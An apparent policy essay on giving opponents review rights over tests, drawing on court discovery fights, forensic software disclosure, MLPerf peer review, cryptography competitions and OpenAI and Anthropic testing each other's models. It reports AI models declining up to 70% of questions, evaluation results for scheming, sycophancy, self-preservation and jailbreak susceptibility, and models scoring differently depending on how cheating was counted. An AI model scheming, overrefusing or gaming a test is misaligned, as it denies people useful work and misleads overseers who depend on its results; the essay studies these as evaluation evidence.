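An engineer who cuts open a broken hinge to look for a flaw may leave nothing for the other side's engineer to examine. In product cases, the side that wants such a test therefore normally sends its opponent a written protocol first, covering what it will do, in what order and with which instruments. The opponent can comment, propose changes, send an expert to watch and receive the data. If they can't agree, a judge decides. In *Mirchandani v. Home Depot*, a 2006 case about a ladder, a federal court in Maryland set out four questions that other courts have often used:

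- Is the test reasonable, necessary and relevant?
- Would it damage the other side's ability to present its case?
- Would a less destructive method do?
- Could safeguards limit the damage?

A party that doesn't give the other side a chance to examine key evidence can lose its case. In *Silvestri v. General Motors*, a driver claimed that his airbag had failed to open in a crash. His experts inspected the car, but nobody told General Motors about the claim until almost three years after the accident, when the car had already been repaired. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his case because the company could no longer examine the main evidence.

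Testers can run a frontier model again after a test, but they may not be able to reuse secret test tasks. Once a developer has seen the tasks, it can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a later score no longer means much. An opponent who objects to the time limit or the scaffold only after such a test has lost the best chance of a fair repeat. This is a reason to let opponents comment on a protocol before the run, even if it delays the start by a few days.

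### Defendants who inspected the software

In criminal cases, the opposing party is often a defendant whose liberty depends on a machine's output. Defendants have argued that they can't challenge that output without reading the code that produced it.

*State v. Chun* concerned the Alcotest, a device that police in New Jersey used to measure alcohol in drivers' breath. Its manufacturer, Draeger, at first resisted disclosing the source code, but eventually one software company examined it for the defendants and another for Draeger. The defendants' reviewers criticised the programming and reported thousands of potential errors. In 2008 the New Jersey Supreme Court decided that most of what they criticised did not affect the readings, and held that the device was reliable enough to use, subject to conditions. But the review had also revealed that when a driver gave a third breath sample because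 the first two disagreed, a memory error could make the reported result wrong, and the court ordered this corrected.

This is roughly what to expect from a hostile reviewer, who has every reason to report anything that looks like a mistake. The court needed an adjudicator with technical help to separate the fault from the complaints about style. Draeger had not corrected the fault before its opponents saw the code.

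In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered that the defence get access to the code of TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. The access was under a protective order and came before the hearing on whether the jury could hear the DNA evidence. The developer had offered an inspection in which the defence's expert could take only handwritten notes and would be liable for $1 million if the material leaked. It also argued that reading the program's roughly 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The court reasoned that without independent scrutiny of the code, nobody could be confident that the program carried out the underlying science correctly. In 2015, however, a California appeals court let the same developer keep the program secret in *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*.

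New York City's medical examiner used another DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, in more than 1,300 criminal cases while refusing to show defence experts the code. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the office to disclose it under a protective order. Nathaniel Adams, an expert for the defence, found an undisclosed function that dropped some of the genetic data from the calculation. Caproni lifted the protective order the next year at the request of ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, which published the code.

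Publication let other researchers measure the hidden function's effect. Jeanna Matthews and colleagues (2019), in *The Right to Confront Your Accusers*, ran the program on 439 samples from the medical examiner's validation study. The function affected 104 of them (23.7%). For people whose DNA was not in a sample, it tended to make a false match look more likely. The office had validated the program, but outsiders could not have found the function by studying the program's outputs, because they did not know to look for it.

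A critic would learn less from reading the source code of a frontier model, because the model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers learned in training. But the software that runs and scores an evaluation is ordinary code, and anyone with a right to read it could easily find a function that quietly dropped some of the failed runs.

### Lawsuits over AI safety tests

Plaintiffs have recently begun to seek AI companies' safety tests. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023 over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram, and later also asked for records about its AI chatbots. Meta objected that chatbots were outside the case and that the request was "entirely infeasible" with two months of fact discovery left. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that Torrez won the dispute on 7 November 2025, though it was not yet clear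 which records Meta would have to produce.

Filings in the case that became public in January 2026 contained documents from discovery in which Meta's safety staff repeatedly raised concerns about presenting chatbots as companions, Storyboard18 reported, citing Reuters. The state's expert witness, Damon McCoy, cited Meta's internal tests, in which chatbots violated the company's content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*.

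The 67% figure was the worst result, since it was reported as "up to" 67%. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reports that the product had not been released. If Meta held it back because of the result, the test served its purpose. An opponent in a lawsuit has no duty to point out either fact, so Meta needed its own chance to reply.

A jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, or $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations of New Mexico's consumer law. In August 2026, a judge ruled on the state's separate claim that Meta had created a public nuisance. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) includes an internal test from June 2019, in which Meta examined the accounts Instagram recommended and found that "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens".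 The judge also cited an outside expert's testimony about how adults and adolescents can draw chatbots into sexualised conversations.

If a company's own test can lead to a finding against it, the company has a reason to test less, or to route the work through lawyers and call it privileged. In a separate case about social media addiction, plaintiffs accused Meta of a "culture of privilege abuse", citing evidence that included Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege. The judge ordered Meta to recheck its privilege claims over 300 documents, according to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. Review rights over AI evaluations would give developers the same incentive unless they also had a duty to run the tests.

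Suits against OpenAI are at an earlier stage. Plaintiffs in twelve California cases allege that ChatGPT caused psychological harm and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate safety testing, according to the National Law Review. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate the cases and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. A commentator in the National Law Review calls discovery "the real battleground" and expects the plaintiffs to ask for internal safety evaluations and red-teaming records.

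In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI too. The states allege that the company rushed from one model release to the next without enough safety testing (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. These are still only allegations, but if the cases go forward, the states could demand the records of those tests.

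Copyright plaintiffs have obtained a great deal of material from OpenAI, although they sought training data and chat logs rather than safety tests. Their cases show how judges respond to objections that developers would probably also raise against adversarial review.

| What the plaintiffs wanted | OpenAI's objection or offer | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset used to train GPT-4 | Handing it over would create security problems. OpenAI offered only the documents of 20,000 words or more. | In January 2025, OpenAI had to give it to the authors' lawyers. |
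| 1.4 billion ChatGPT logs at first, then 20 million | Users' privacy and the burden. OpenAI offered to run the searches itself. | In November 2025, OpenAI had to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed. |

The ruling on the dataset appears in Law360's *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*, and OpenAI's counter-offer appears in Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). The judge in the second dispute, Ona Wang, rejected the proposal that OpenAI do the searching, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that she found OpenAI had not explained how users' privacy was at risk when a protective order already covered the logs.

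In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows these cases, she also found that the employee OpenAI chose to testify for it was not properly prepared, and that this and a pattern of objections had obstructed the questioning. In July, The New York Times and other publishers asked the court to penalize OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the court for two years about whether it could search its own data. OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in the litigation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) notes that the testimony behind the accusation is largely redacted in the public file, so outsiders can't easily judge it. The Times had sued in late 2023, so the case also shows how slow a right of inspection can be against a reluctant company.

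Opponents also keep some of their own tests secret. In one copyright case, authors' lawyers prompted ChatGPT to summarise their clients' books and filed some of the results. OpenAI asked for all the prompts and outputs, including any that did not support the authors' claims. In 2024 the court protected the tests as work product, according to Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026). OpenAI has since asked for the prompts behind a similar exhibit from the New York Times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). The work-product rule lets lawyers prepare a case without helping the other side, but it would be a bad rule for a safety evaluation because a critic could try a thousand prompts and publish only the ten worst answers.

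Discovery gives the opposing side access to evidence, but what the public sees is decided separately. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, and the company filed his chat transcripts under seal. OpenAI says the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

A judge had to decide this question in a case about a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that victims, their families and the provincial government sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT engaged with the shooter's violent fantasies before the attack. OpenAI had removed one of the shooter's accounts in June 2025, but a second stayed active, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*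 (2026).

OpenAI wanted the conversations kept secret, arguing partly that a federal privacy law covered them. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused and ordered that they be released on 8 December, according to *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026). Operational guidance on making weapons or explosives and some identifying details stay sealed, as the plaintiffs had requested.

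Corley required OpenAI to give specific, compelling reasons for secrecy, and she decided whether they were good enough. When Anthropic redacted METR's report, it gave its reasons to METR and a parliamentary committee, but neither had the power to reject them.

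## What happens when competitors check each other's benchmark results?

A court can force a company to show its tests to an opponent, but companies that sell computers for AI do so voluntarily because each wants to know how its rivals got their numbers. They compete in MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that measure how fast a system trains AI models or runs finished ones (inference). Nvidia, AMD, Intel and companies that build servers around their chips take part. A good score helps sell very expensive machines, so every company is tempted to exaggerate and has a reason to catch the others doing it.

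The industry consortium MLCommons runs MLPerf and aims to publish inference results about every six months, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* page.

### A committee of competitors

A review committee decides whether the results are valid. Under MLPerf's rules as of May 2024, the committee includes some MLCommons officers and working-group chairs, but normally only the submitters, the organisations that entered results in that round, vote. Each has one vote and may use it even in a dispute about its own entry.

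Most review bodies would ask an accused member to step aside from the vote on its own case. MLPerf lets the company vote and relies on a "balance of interests", because the other voters have a stake too. If the accused company had to abstain, its competitors would decide the case alone.

Voting for yourself has little effect when there are many voters. The most popular test in the September 2025 round had 24 submitters, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025). If those 24 were the only voters, a company's own vote could help it only if the other 23 split 12 to 11 against it, and even then it would only produce a tie. A non-submitter, usually a chair, breaks ties, though the last resort on MLPerf's list is a random number generator.

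The committee tries to reach "grudging consensus" before it votes, and a simple majority settles ordinary disputes between two options. At least two-thirds of the submitters must agree to depart from the rules, or to exclude an entry as deceptive or of no interest to the community. With 24 voters, that means 16 votes, so an accused company would need eight allies to block its exclusion.

Counting votes probably makes the balance look more even than it is. Under MLPerf's rules, a parent company and its subsidiaries share a single vote, but several server makers may depend on the same chip supplier and still have one vote each.

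### Twenty-six days from submission to publication

The companies settle most arguments about the test long before anyone runs it. MLPerf's timetable for a new benchmark starts 28 weeks before submission. A task force drafts the benchmark, then an advisory board approves it or asks for changes. The board is meant to bring in opinions from non-submitters. The code is final four weeks before the deadline. In the last week, inference submitters receive random seeds for the software that sends queries to their systems, which makes it harder to prepare for a particular sequence of queries.

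Each company then uploads its results, code and logs in an encrypted file. Half an hour after the deadline, every company receives a summary of all the results, so nobody can adjust a claim after seeing a competitor's. The review follows this schedule.

| Week | What the submitters do |
|---|---|
| 1. Objections | They read each other's code and results and file objections by Friday. Each must review at least one other entry, usually from a company with a similar number of results. |
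| 2. Decisions | Companies answer the objections on Monday. The committee decides the easy ones on Tuesday and asks for more information about the rest, which it decides on Thursday. |
| 3. Corrections | The committee settles all scores on Tuesday. Final code is due on Wednesday, which is also the last chance to withdraw a result. |
| 4. Publication | MLCommons releases all the results and code on Wednesday. |

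This took 26 days in the 2022 calendar. MLPerf's submitters had already agreed on their own protocol, a step that took the psi researchers nine months.

A strict format for objections also saves time. The objector must name itself, cite the offending lines of code and identify the broken rule. A rival that wanted to complain about sandbagging in every round would have no lines to cite. Other companies can add their names to an objection, and it lapses if every company removes its name. If the accused company admits the fault, it can start fixing it without waiting for a ruling, and the objector then checks the fix. If they still disagree, the committee can accept the fix, ask the company to withdraw the result, or move the entry to the "open" division, which has looser rules on changing the model.

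The committee can also waive a fault that changes performance by less than 2% in total and doesn't change the competitive order, on the understanding that the company will correct it next time. Suppose a system scores 1,000 queries a second, but 15 of those come from a forbidden shortcut. Its proper score is 985, a difference of 1.5%. The committee could waive the fault if the nearest rival scored 950, but not if the rival scored 990, because the correction would reverse their order. An evaluator of frontier models could similarly ignore any objection that could not move a result across a danger threshold.

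### What outsiders can learn about disputes

MLPerf keeps its review committee's agenda, discussions and votes confidential, and MLCommons deletes the private repository of submissions when the next round becomes public. After seeing everyone's scores, a company can withdraw its own in the third week if they look poor, without the public knowing. The published results are therefore a selection, much like the ten worst answers a critic picks from a thousand prompts.

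This makes it hard to judge how well the review works. AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf* reports that all the company's results in the September 2026 round passed peer review, and explains how to reproduce them. Passing a review by Nvidia is some evidence that the results are sound, but a reader can't tell whether competitors found nothing wrong or objected and lost the vote.

One public dispute began in August 2022, when some submitters missed the deadline for inference results and the committee had to vote on what to do. It continued in MLCommons' *Late submissions restricted to only extraordinary circumstances*, a discussion of a proposed rule change. Arjun Suresh, who represented one submitter, proposed extra time for companies that had finished their tests but were still packaging the files. Dilip Sequeira of Nvidia replied that packaging was no different from any other engineering work, and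 that companies would use the extra time to keep improving their systems. He recalled that an earlier late entry had made the review "extremely contentious".

Suresh's main worry was that if the committee voted on one company's late entry, it might be unfair to refuse another company a vote in the next round. Under MLPerf's rules, however, committee decisions do not set precedents. Suresh also thought most submitters had never heard of the existing one-hour grace period, which was in a different document from the inference policies.

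The participants drafted a compromise that excused late entries only when a fault in MLCommons' checking software had prevented the upload. The May 2024 rules don't include this compromise. They keep the one-hour grace period, which MLPerf promises to advertise "as little as possible", and allow up to 72 hours for emergencies such as hurricanes if the committee approves.

An hour mattered to these companies because they compete over small differences in speed. Much of the quarrel arose because people hadn't read a rule and the committee could decide similar cases differently. An adjudicator of safety evaluations could avoid some of this by publishing the reasons for its decisions and following them in later cases.

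### Audits and advertising

MLPerf also audits some systems, because reading a competitor's code doesn't prove that the code produced the published numbers. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, October 2022) describes the procedure. The auditor signs a non-disclosure agreement and connects to the system remotely, or watches a shared screen and tells the company which commands to run. The audit takes at least four hours and sometimes several days. The auditor checks that the hardware and software match the submission, chooses which tests to repeat, and compares the results with the originals, by convention treating a difference of 2% as material.

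The auditor can also check for cheating, such as a system that has stored the right answers in advance instead of calculating them. To test for this, the auditor can have the company damage the model slightly, for example by removing a layer. A system that calculates its answers will run at about the same speed but give bad answers, whereas one with stored answers might still get them right. The auditor can also ask for evidence that the company's software speeds up models outside the benchmark.

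After publication, MLPerf relies less on competing interests to balance each other. Any member of MLCommons can challenge a published result, and at least four chairs screen the challenge. If they take it up, they appoint an investigator without a conflict of interest. The rules describe the problem at this stage as a non-compliant entry whose correction would reduce performance by more than 5%. A 3% fault could therefore matter before publication but be too small to reopen the result afterwards.

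Companies accept all this partly because the review affects how they may advertise their scores. Under MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, a company that skips the review must label its score "unverified". A company that breaks the guidelines has three business days to take the material down, and MLCommons can criticise it publicly or bar it from future rounds.

Correct numbers can still mislead. When MLCommons published results in April 2026, Nvidia, AMD and Intel all claimed top spots. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) pointed out that the results were only partly comparable because the companies had used different configurations, models and scenarios. A safety evaluation could mislead readers in the same way if the developer reported a sound result for an easy test.

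### A fault that SPEC's reviewers missed

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) has used peer review for much longer. Computer makers founded it in 1988, and member companies review results for its processor benchmarks before SPEC posts them.

In early 2024, SPEC marked more than 2,000 published results as non-compliant. The companies that submitted them had used an Intel compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. SPEC ruled that the compiler sped up one program in the benchmark with a technique that relied on advance knowledge of that program and had little use elsewhere. Some of the results had been public for more than a year.

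The competitors had a strong motive to find the shortcut but still took a long time, probably because it was inside a commercial compiler and not in anything the submitters had written. MLPerf's auditors could catch such a trick by checking whether the software also speeds up other models. A similar problem could arise in frontier evaluations, where an opponent who reads only the scoring code may not notice that a developer has trained its model on tasks very close to the test.

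### Cryptographers break each other's designs

When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) needs a new way to encrypt data, it often holds a public competition in which the entrants try to break each other's designs.

NIST began one such competition in 1997 to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard, which now protects much of the world's data, and accepted 15 candidates. One was Magenta, from Deutsche Telekom. Its designers presented it at a conference in August 1998, where a group of cryptographers, including designers of the rival candidates Serpent and Twofish, worked out an attack on it. Serpent and Twofish later reached the final, but NIST chose Rijndael, a Belgian design, in 2000.

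In a later competition, for encryption that could withstand quantum computers, designers of two entries attacked each other's schemes. The entries, LUOV and Rainbow, were related schemes for digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message. Jintai Ding, one of Rainbow's designers, and colleagues published attacks on LUOV, and NIST dropped it in 2020. Rainbow became one of three finalists for signatures. In 2022 Ward Beullens, one of LUOV's designers, showed how to recover a secret key for Rainbow's lowest security level in about 53 hours on a laptop, and NIST did not select Rainbow.

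Ding and Beullens each had a professional interest in seeing the other's scheme fail, but nobody had to consider their motives because any competent cryptographer could check the attacks. This is encouraging for giving review rights to opponents in interest. NIST also made the decision itself. Competitors could submit attacks and argue about them but, unlike MLPerf's submitters, could not vote.

Rivals can also miss a real fault. Another candidate in the quantum competition, SIKE, survived almost five years of public scrutiny. Then Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, who had not designed a competing entry, broke one version in about an hour on a single processor core. They could do this because the design was public. SIKE might have survived longer if the design had been open only to rival entrants.

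### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety evaluations on the other's released models, and they published the results in August. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public developer interface and compared them with four of its own models, including the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini.

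| What OpenAI tested | What it found |
|---|---|
| Obeying the developer's instructions when a user tries to override them | The Claude models did very well, and slightly better than o3 when the two sets of instructions conflicted. |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training | The Claude models scored lower than o3 and o4-mini. They were most vulnerable to harmful requests phrased as questions about the past. |
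| Avoiding false statements without access to the web | The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's two reasoning models answered more often but also made more things up. |
| Scheming | Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates. Opus 4 did worse with its reasoning switched on. |

The jailbreak result is a good test of whether a rival can be fair. In one part, an automatic grader scored answers to 60 forbidden questions, each asked in about 20 variations, and the Claude models came out slightly behind. OpenAI could have embarrassed a competitor by publishing the raw scores, but its staff read many of the answers and found that the grader often marked a polite redirection as a failure, and did so more often for Claude. They concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap.

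The test of conflicting instructions was biased in the other direction. OpenAI's red team developed the attacks against particular models, then replayed the same messages to the others. Claude may be vulnerable to different attacks, so its high score is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not a strict comparison.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Anthropic was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than o3 did. OpenAI replied that the areas for improvement generally matched its own research priorities, and that its newer model, GPT-5, already resisted misuse better and was less sycophantic.

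That reply shows how little the exercise could change. The models were already public, and OpenAI had launched a successor by the time the results appeared. Neither company reviewed the other's safety case or had a right to object to the protocols the other had used to approve its models for release. Each could only run its own tests on the finished models, which was useful as a loose form of replication.

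OpenAI and Anthropic have apparently not repeated their cross-testing, at least in public, although iAfrica reported that researchers had hoped it would become regular practice. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies discussed a second, legally binding arrangement in 2026. Under the proposed terms, as summarised in the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each company would have had access to the other's commercial models through the developer interface, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

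*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), which relies on a podcast's summary, reports that the two companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests plausible obstacles: a tester learns where a competitor's model breaks, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. The promise not to keep data would have reduced the risk of imitation.

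Liability may be a harder problem. If a company releases a model despite a rival's written warning, anyone the model harms can request that warning in discovery. Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said the liability "would be enormous". This would encourage companies to listen to each other, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to prefer that no warning exists. Ehsan argues that requiring every developer to take part would help, because a company could no longer avoid the warning by opting out.

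### Contracts that keep rivals out

A developer can also stop a rival from testing its models by closing the rival's account. On 1 August 2025, less than four weeks before the joint results appeared, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic's commercial terms prohibit customers from reverse engineering its models or using them to build competing products. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had used its coding tool, Claude Code, before the launch of GPT-5.

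An OpenAI spokesperson said the access allowed for industry-standard benchmarking and safety improvements, according to Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*.

OpenAI had connected Anthropic's Claude to its internal tools and compared the two companies' models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI access for "benchmarking and safety evaluations".

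This exception is welcome but hard to apply. If OpenAI asks Claude about self-harm and studies its responses, it is evaluating Claude's safety, but it may also use what it learns to improve GPT-5. Anthropic decides which of these OpenAI is doing, and the company being tested should not make that decision. A rival whose access depends on this exception has no right to challenge the decision.

Software companies have restricted unwelcome tests for decades. In the early 1980s, the database researcher David DeWitt published benchmarks in which Oracle's product did badly. Oracle later forbade customers to publish benchmark results without permission, and other database companies adopted similar "DeWitt clauses".

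Amazon's cloud business has a more promising rule. Customers may publish benchmarks of its services if they include everything needed to repeat them. In return, Amazon may test those customers' products and publish the results, even if their terms forbid it. AI developers could adopt a similar clause for safety tests. It would stop a company from testing its rivals while using its own contract to prevent them from testing it, though it would not give anyone access to unreleased models.

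### Why speed is easier to contest than safety

MLPerf's submitters agree that a faster system is better as long as its answers are accurate enough. OpenAI and Anthropic had no similar agreement on what counts as a good result. A model that refuses 70% of questions tells fewer falsehoods but is less useful, and a developer could defend refusing more or answering more. If the two companies had voted on which model was safer, each would probably have favored the measure on which its own model did well.

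Submitters can also repeat a speed test and expect nearly the same number. MLPerf treats a difference of 2% as material, while METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR counted cheating. A rival could not say that such a result had failed to replicate until both sides agreed on the scoring.

A chipmaker also wants the highest score it can get, so nobody has to worry that it hasn't tried hard enough, whereas a developer testing for dangerous abilities may welcome a low score, which weak elicitation will produce. MLPerf's reviewers mostly look for companies that broke the rules to raise a score. Reviewers of a safety test would often have to look for what the developer failed to do, which is harder to find by reading code.

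MLPerf also subjects every submitter to review. A company that files petty objections in the spring will have its own code reviewed by the same competitors in the autumn. Mutual review rights would restrain another AI developer in the same way, but not a campaign group or an injured user, who has no model to inspect. The balance of interests also depends on having many voters. With only four developers, a two-thirds vote requires three, so any three could exclude the fourth's result.

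Cryptography is a better model for some safety disputes. If a developer concludes that its model can't break into a certain kind of network, a rival with access can refute this by getting the model to do it, and an adjudicator can check the demonstration without trusting the rival. Claims about what a model would do outside a test, or whether a company's monitoring would catch it in time, can rarely be refuted as conclusively.

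## Who should have standing, and how could they see confidential material?

MLPerf gives votes only to the companies that enter its benchmarks. If frontier evaluations worked the same way, only other AI developers could contest a test, though many other people have reasons to object. These people would notice different faults, and some would be much riskier to trust with the evidence.

| Candidate | What it would notice | What it wants | Expertise | Whom it answers to |
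|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | Weak elicitation, training on tasks close to the test, misleading comparisons | Market share, and a look at a competitor's methods | The best available | Shareholders |
| Safety critics | Threats that the developer left out, conclusions that go beyond the evidence | More caution, sometimes a halt to development | Strong in a few research groups, thin in most campaign groups | Funders, sometimes members |
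| Sceptics of AI risk | Tests that exaggerate danger, such as tidy tasks standing in for real work | Fewer restrictions, or better science | Often strong in statistics, forecasting or machine learning | Academic peers, sometimes industry funders |
| Workers and users | Gaps between written safeguards and daily practice | Secure jobs, products that work | Detailed knowledge of use, little of test design | Unions answer to members, but most users have no representative |
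| Injured people | Harms that no test covered | Compensation, an explanation | They have to hire it | Themselves |
| Elected bodies | Whether the public would accept a risk that the developer calls low | Answers, and votes | Little of their own | Voters |
| Foreign governments | Danger to their own citizens and networks, tests run only in English | Security, and technological advantage | Strong in the few that have testing institutes | Their own citizens, at best |

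Rival developers would make the best reviewers, but they are the ones a developer most wants to keep out. When OpenAI tested Claude, OpenAI's staff knew enough to see that the automatic grader was wrong. The same knowledge would help them copy anything useful they saw.

Sceptics who doubt that a model is dangerous are easy to overlook when granting standing, because most worries about evaluations concern dangers that tests miss. But a false alarm can keep a useful model from people who need it, and after a few, developers may stop taking thresholds seriously. A sceptic would have pressed METR on its own finding that AI agents do worse on messy tasks.

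A developer's employees know whether the company's monitoring covers every use of a model. After the dismissals at OpenAI, they may hesitate to report gaps, but a union or works council could do so without naming anyone. Injured people know less about the company but may point to a harm that nobody tested for. For example, the plaintiffs who allege that ChatGPT caused psychological harm would learn little from a test of whether a model can make weapons. But their claim for damages gives them a reason to call every test inadequate.

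Elected bodies have the best claim to speak for the public, and Liam Byrne's committee asked for METR's redacted evidence when nobody else with any authority had. The committee would probably need outside experts to interpret that evidence.

Foreign governments are the hardest case. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that joint safety work can make a rival's models more capable, reveal national-security information through weapons-related tests, or let a hostile partner plant a hidden flaw in shared software. It argues that work on protocols and on ways to verify claims about AI is particularly suitable for cooperation. One precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. A foreign government could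 similarly help design a test without seeing the answers to its most dangerous questions.

### When do competing interests bring out the truth?

None of these candidates is neutral, but economists have found conditions under which a decision-maker can learn the truth from people who each want a particular answer. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) studied parties who can hide evidence but not fake it. They found that even one self-interested party may be enough to reveal the truth if the decision-maker is well informed and knows what that party wants.

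Suppose a developer's test shows low, medium or high danger, and the developer can either publish the result or stay silent. A developer with a low result will publish it. A shrewd regulator will therefore take silence to mean medium or high, so a developer with a medium result will also publish, to avoid being suspected of a high one. Silence can then only mean high, so the regulator learns the result in every case without an opponent's help.

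A less shrewd regulator might take silence to mean there was nothing to report. An opponent helps in that case, because it would willingly publish the high result. As Gentzkow and Kamenica describe the condition from Milgrom and Roberts' work, all the information is disclosed if, whatever the truth is, somebody wants it known.

But that person must also have the evidence. If only the developer has it, a critic who wants the high result published has nothing to publish. The regulator must then go back to interpreting the developer's silence, which can have innocent explanations. The developer may not have run the test, or it may be protecting a trade secret, as Anthropic said it was when it refused Byrne's request. If the regulator treated every redaction as bad news, it would punish honest companies, but it would learn very little if it accepted every excuse. A right of inspection helps by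 giving the evidence to someone who wants to use it.

Assuming that nobody can fake evidence also rules out less than it seems to. A developer that does a poor job of eliciting a model's capabilities gets a real score, with real logs, that is too low. The developer hasn't forged or hidden anything, because its test never produced the evidence of danger. An opponent could get that evidence only by running a better test.

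### Why two advocates may find more than one investigator

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked who would do the work of looking for evidence. They published their full argument in *Advocates* (1999), but Tirole had already given a simple version in *The Internal Organization of Government* (1993).

In the AI case, a regulator can release a model, block it, or compromise by releasing it to a few customers. There may be one piece of evidence for release and one for blocking. Looking for either piece takes effort K and succeeds with probability x. The regulator follows the evidence if only one piece turns up, and compromises if both or neither do. It can't easily judge how hard an investigator worked, so it pays investigators according to the final decision.

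Suppose x is 0.6, and a single investigator earns 100 for a clear decision either way and nothing for a compromise. The investigator's average earnings are

one search: 0.6 × 100 − K = 60 − K

both searches: 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 100 − 2K = 48 − 2K.

The second search takes effort and also lowers the expected payment, because finding both pieces of evidence leads to a compromise. Tirole shows that when x is above one half, no payments based on the decision will make one person do both searches.

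The regulator could instead hire two advocates and pay one only for a release and the other only for a block. At x = 0.4, if both search, each wins with probability x(1 − x), or 0.24, so a prize of K/0.24, about 4.2K, is just enough to make searching worthwhile. The regulator then pays 2K on average, which is what the two searches cost. A single investigator will also do both searches for a large enough prize when x is below one half, but at x = 0.4 Tirole's equations imply an average bill of 6K instead of 2K.

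This is an argument only against neutral investigators whose rewards depend on the decision. If the regulator could pay for each piece of evidence, Tirole notes, one investigator would do as well as two. METR takes no cash from developers, and its reputation depends partly on how well it reasons, which is close to being rewarded for evidence. But other experts can reward good reasoning only if they can see it. Heavy redaction leaves them little to judge except the conclusion, so the case for opposing advocates becomes stronger as developers redact more.

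Advocates also have a drawback in that one who finds evidence for the other side has a strong incentive to hide it. Tirole expects this to produce too many compromises, because one side hides what it found while the other finds nothing. A single investigator may also hide evidence, dropping one of two conflicting findings to have something decisive to report.

*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) added time to the model. If both sides search for evidence at once and one finds something early, the other may stop looking unless the decision-maker pays extra to keep it searching. Letting one side finish first solves this, because the decision-maker can then base the second side's reward on what the first found. However, searching in turn takes longer or gathers less evidence. A developer that publishes its safety case before a critic writes a counter-case already follows this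 order.

The advocates in Tirole's example are equally good at finding evidence, but a developer and an outside critic would not be. A critic wins only if it finds something and the developer doesn't. If the developer's chance of success is 0.6 and the critic's is only 0.05 because it can use just the public version of the model, the critic's prize must be at least K/(0.05 × 0.4), or 50K. If access raised the critic's chance to 0.6, the prize could fall to about 4.2K, so making up for a lack of access with money alone is expensive.

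Tirole also assumes that someone then makes the best decision on the evidence, which he calls a "strong assumption". This assumption is very strong for frontier AI, where the developer usually decides whether to release its own model.

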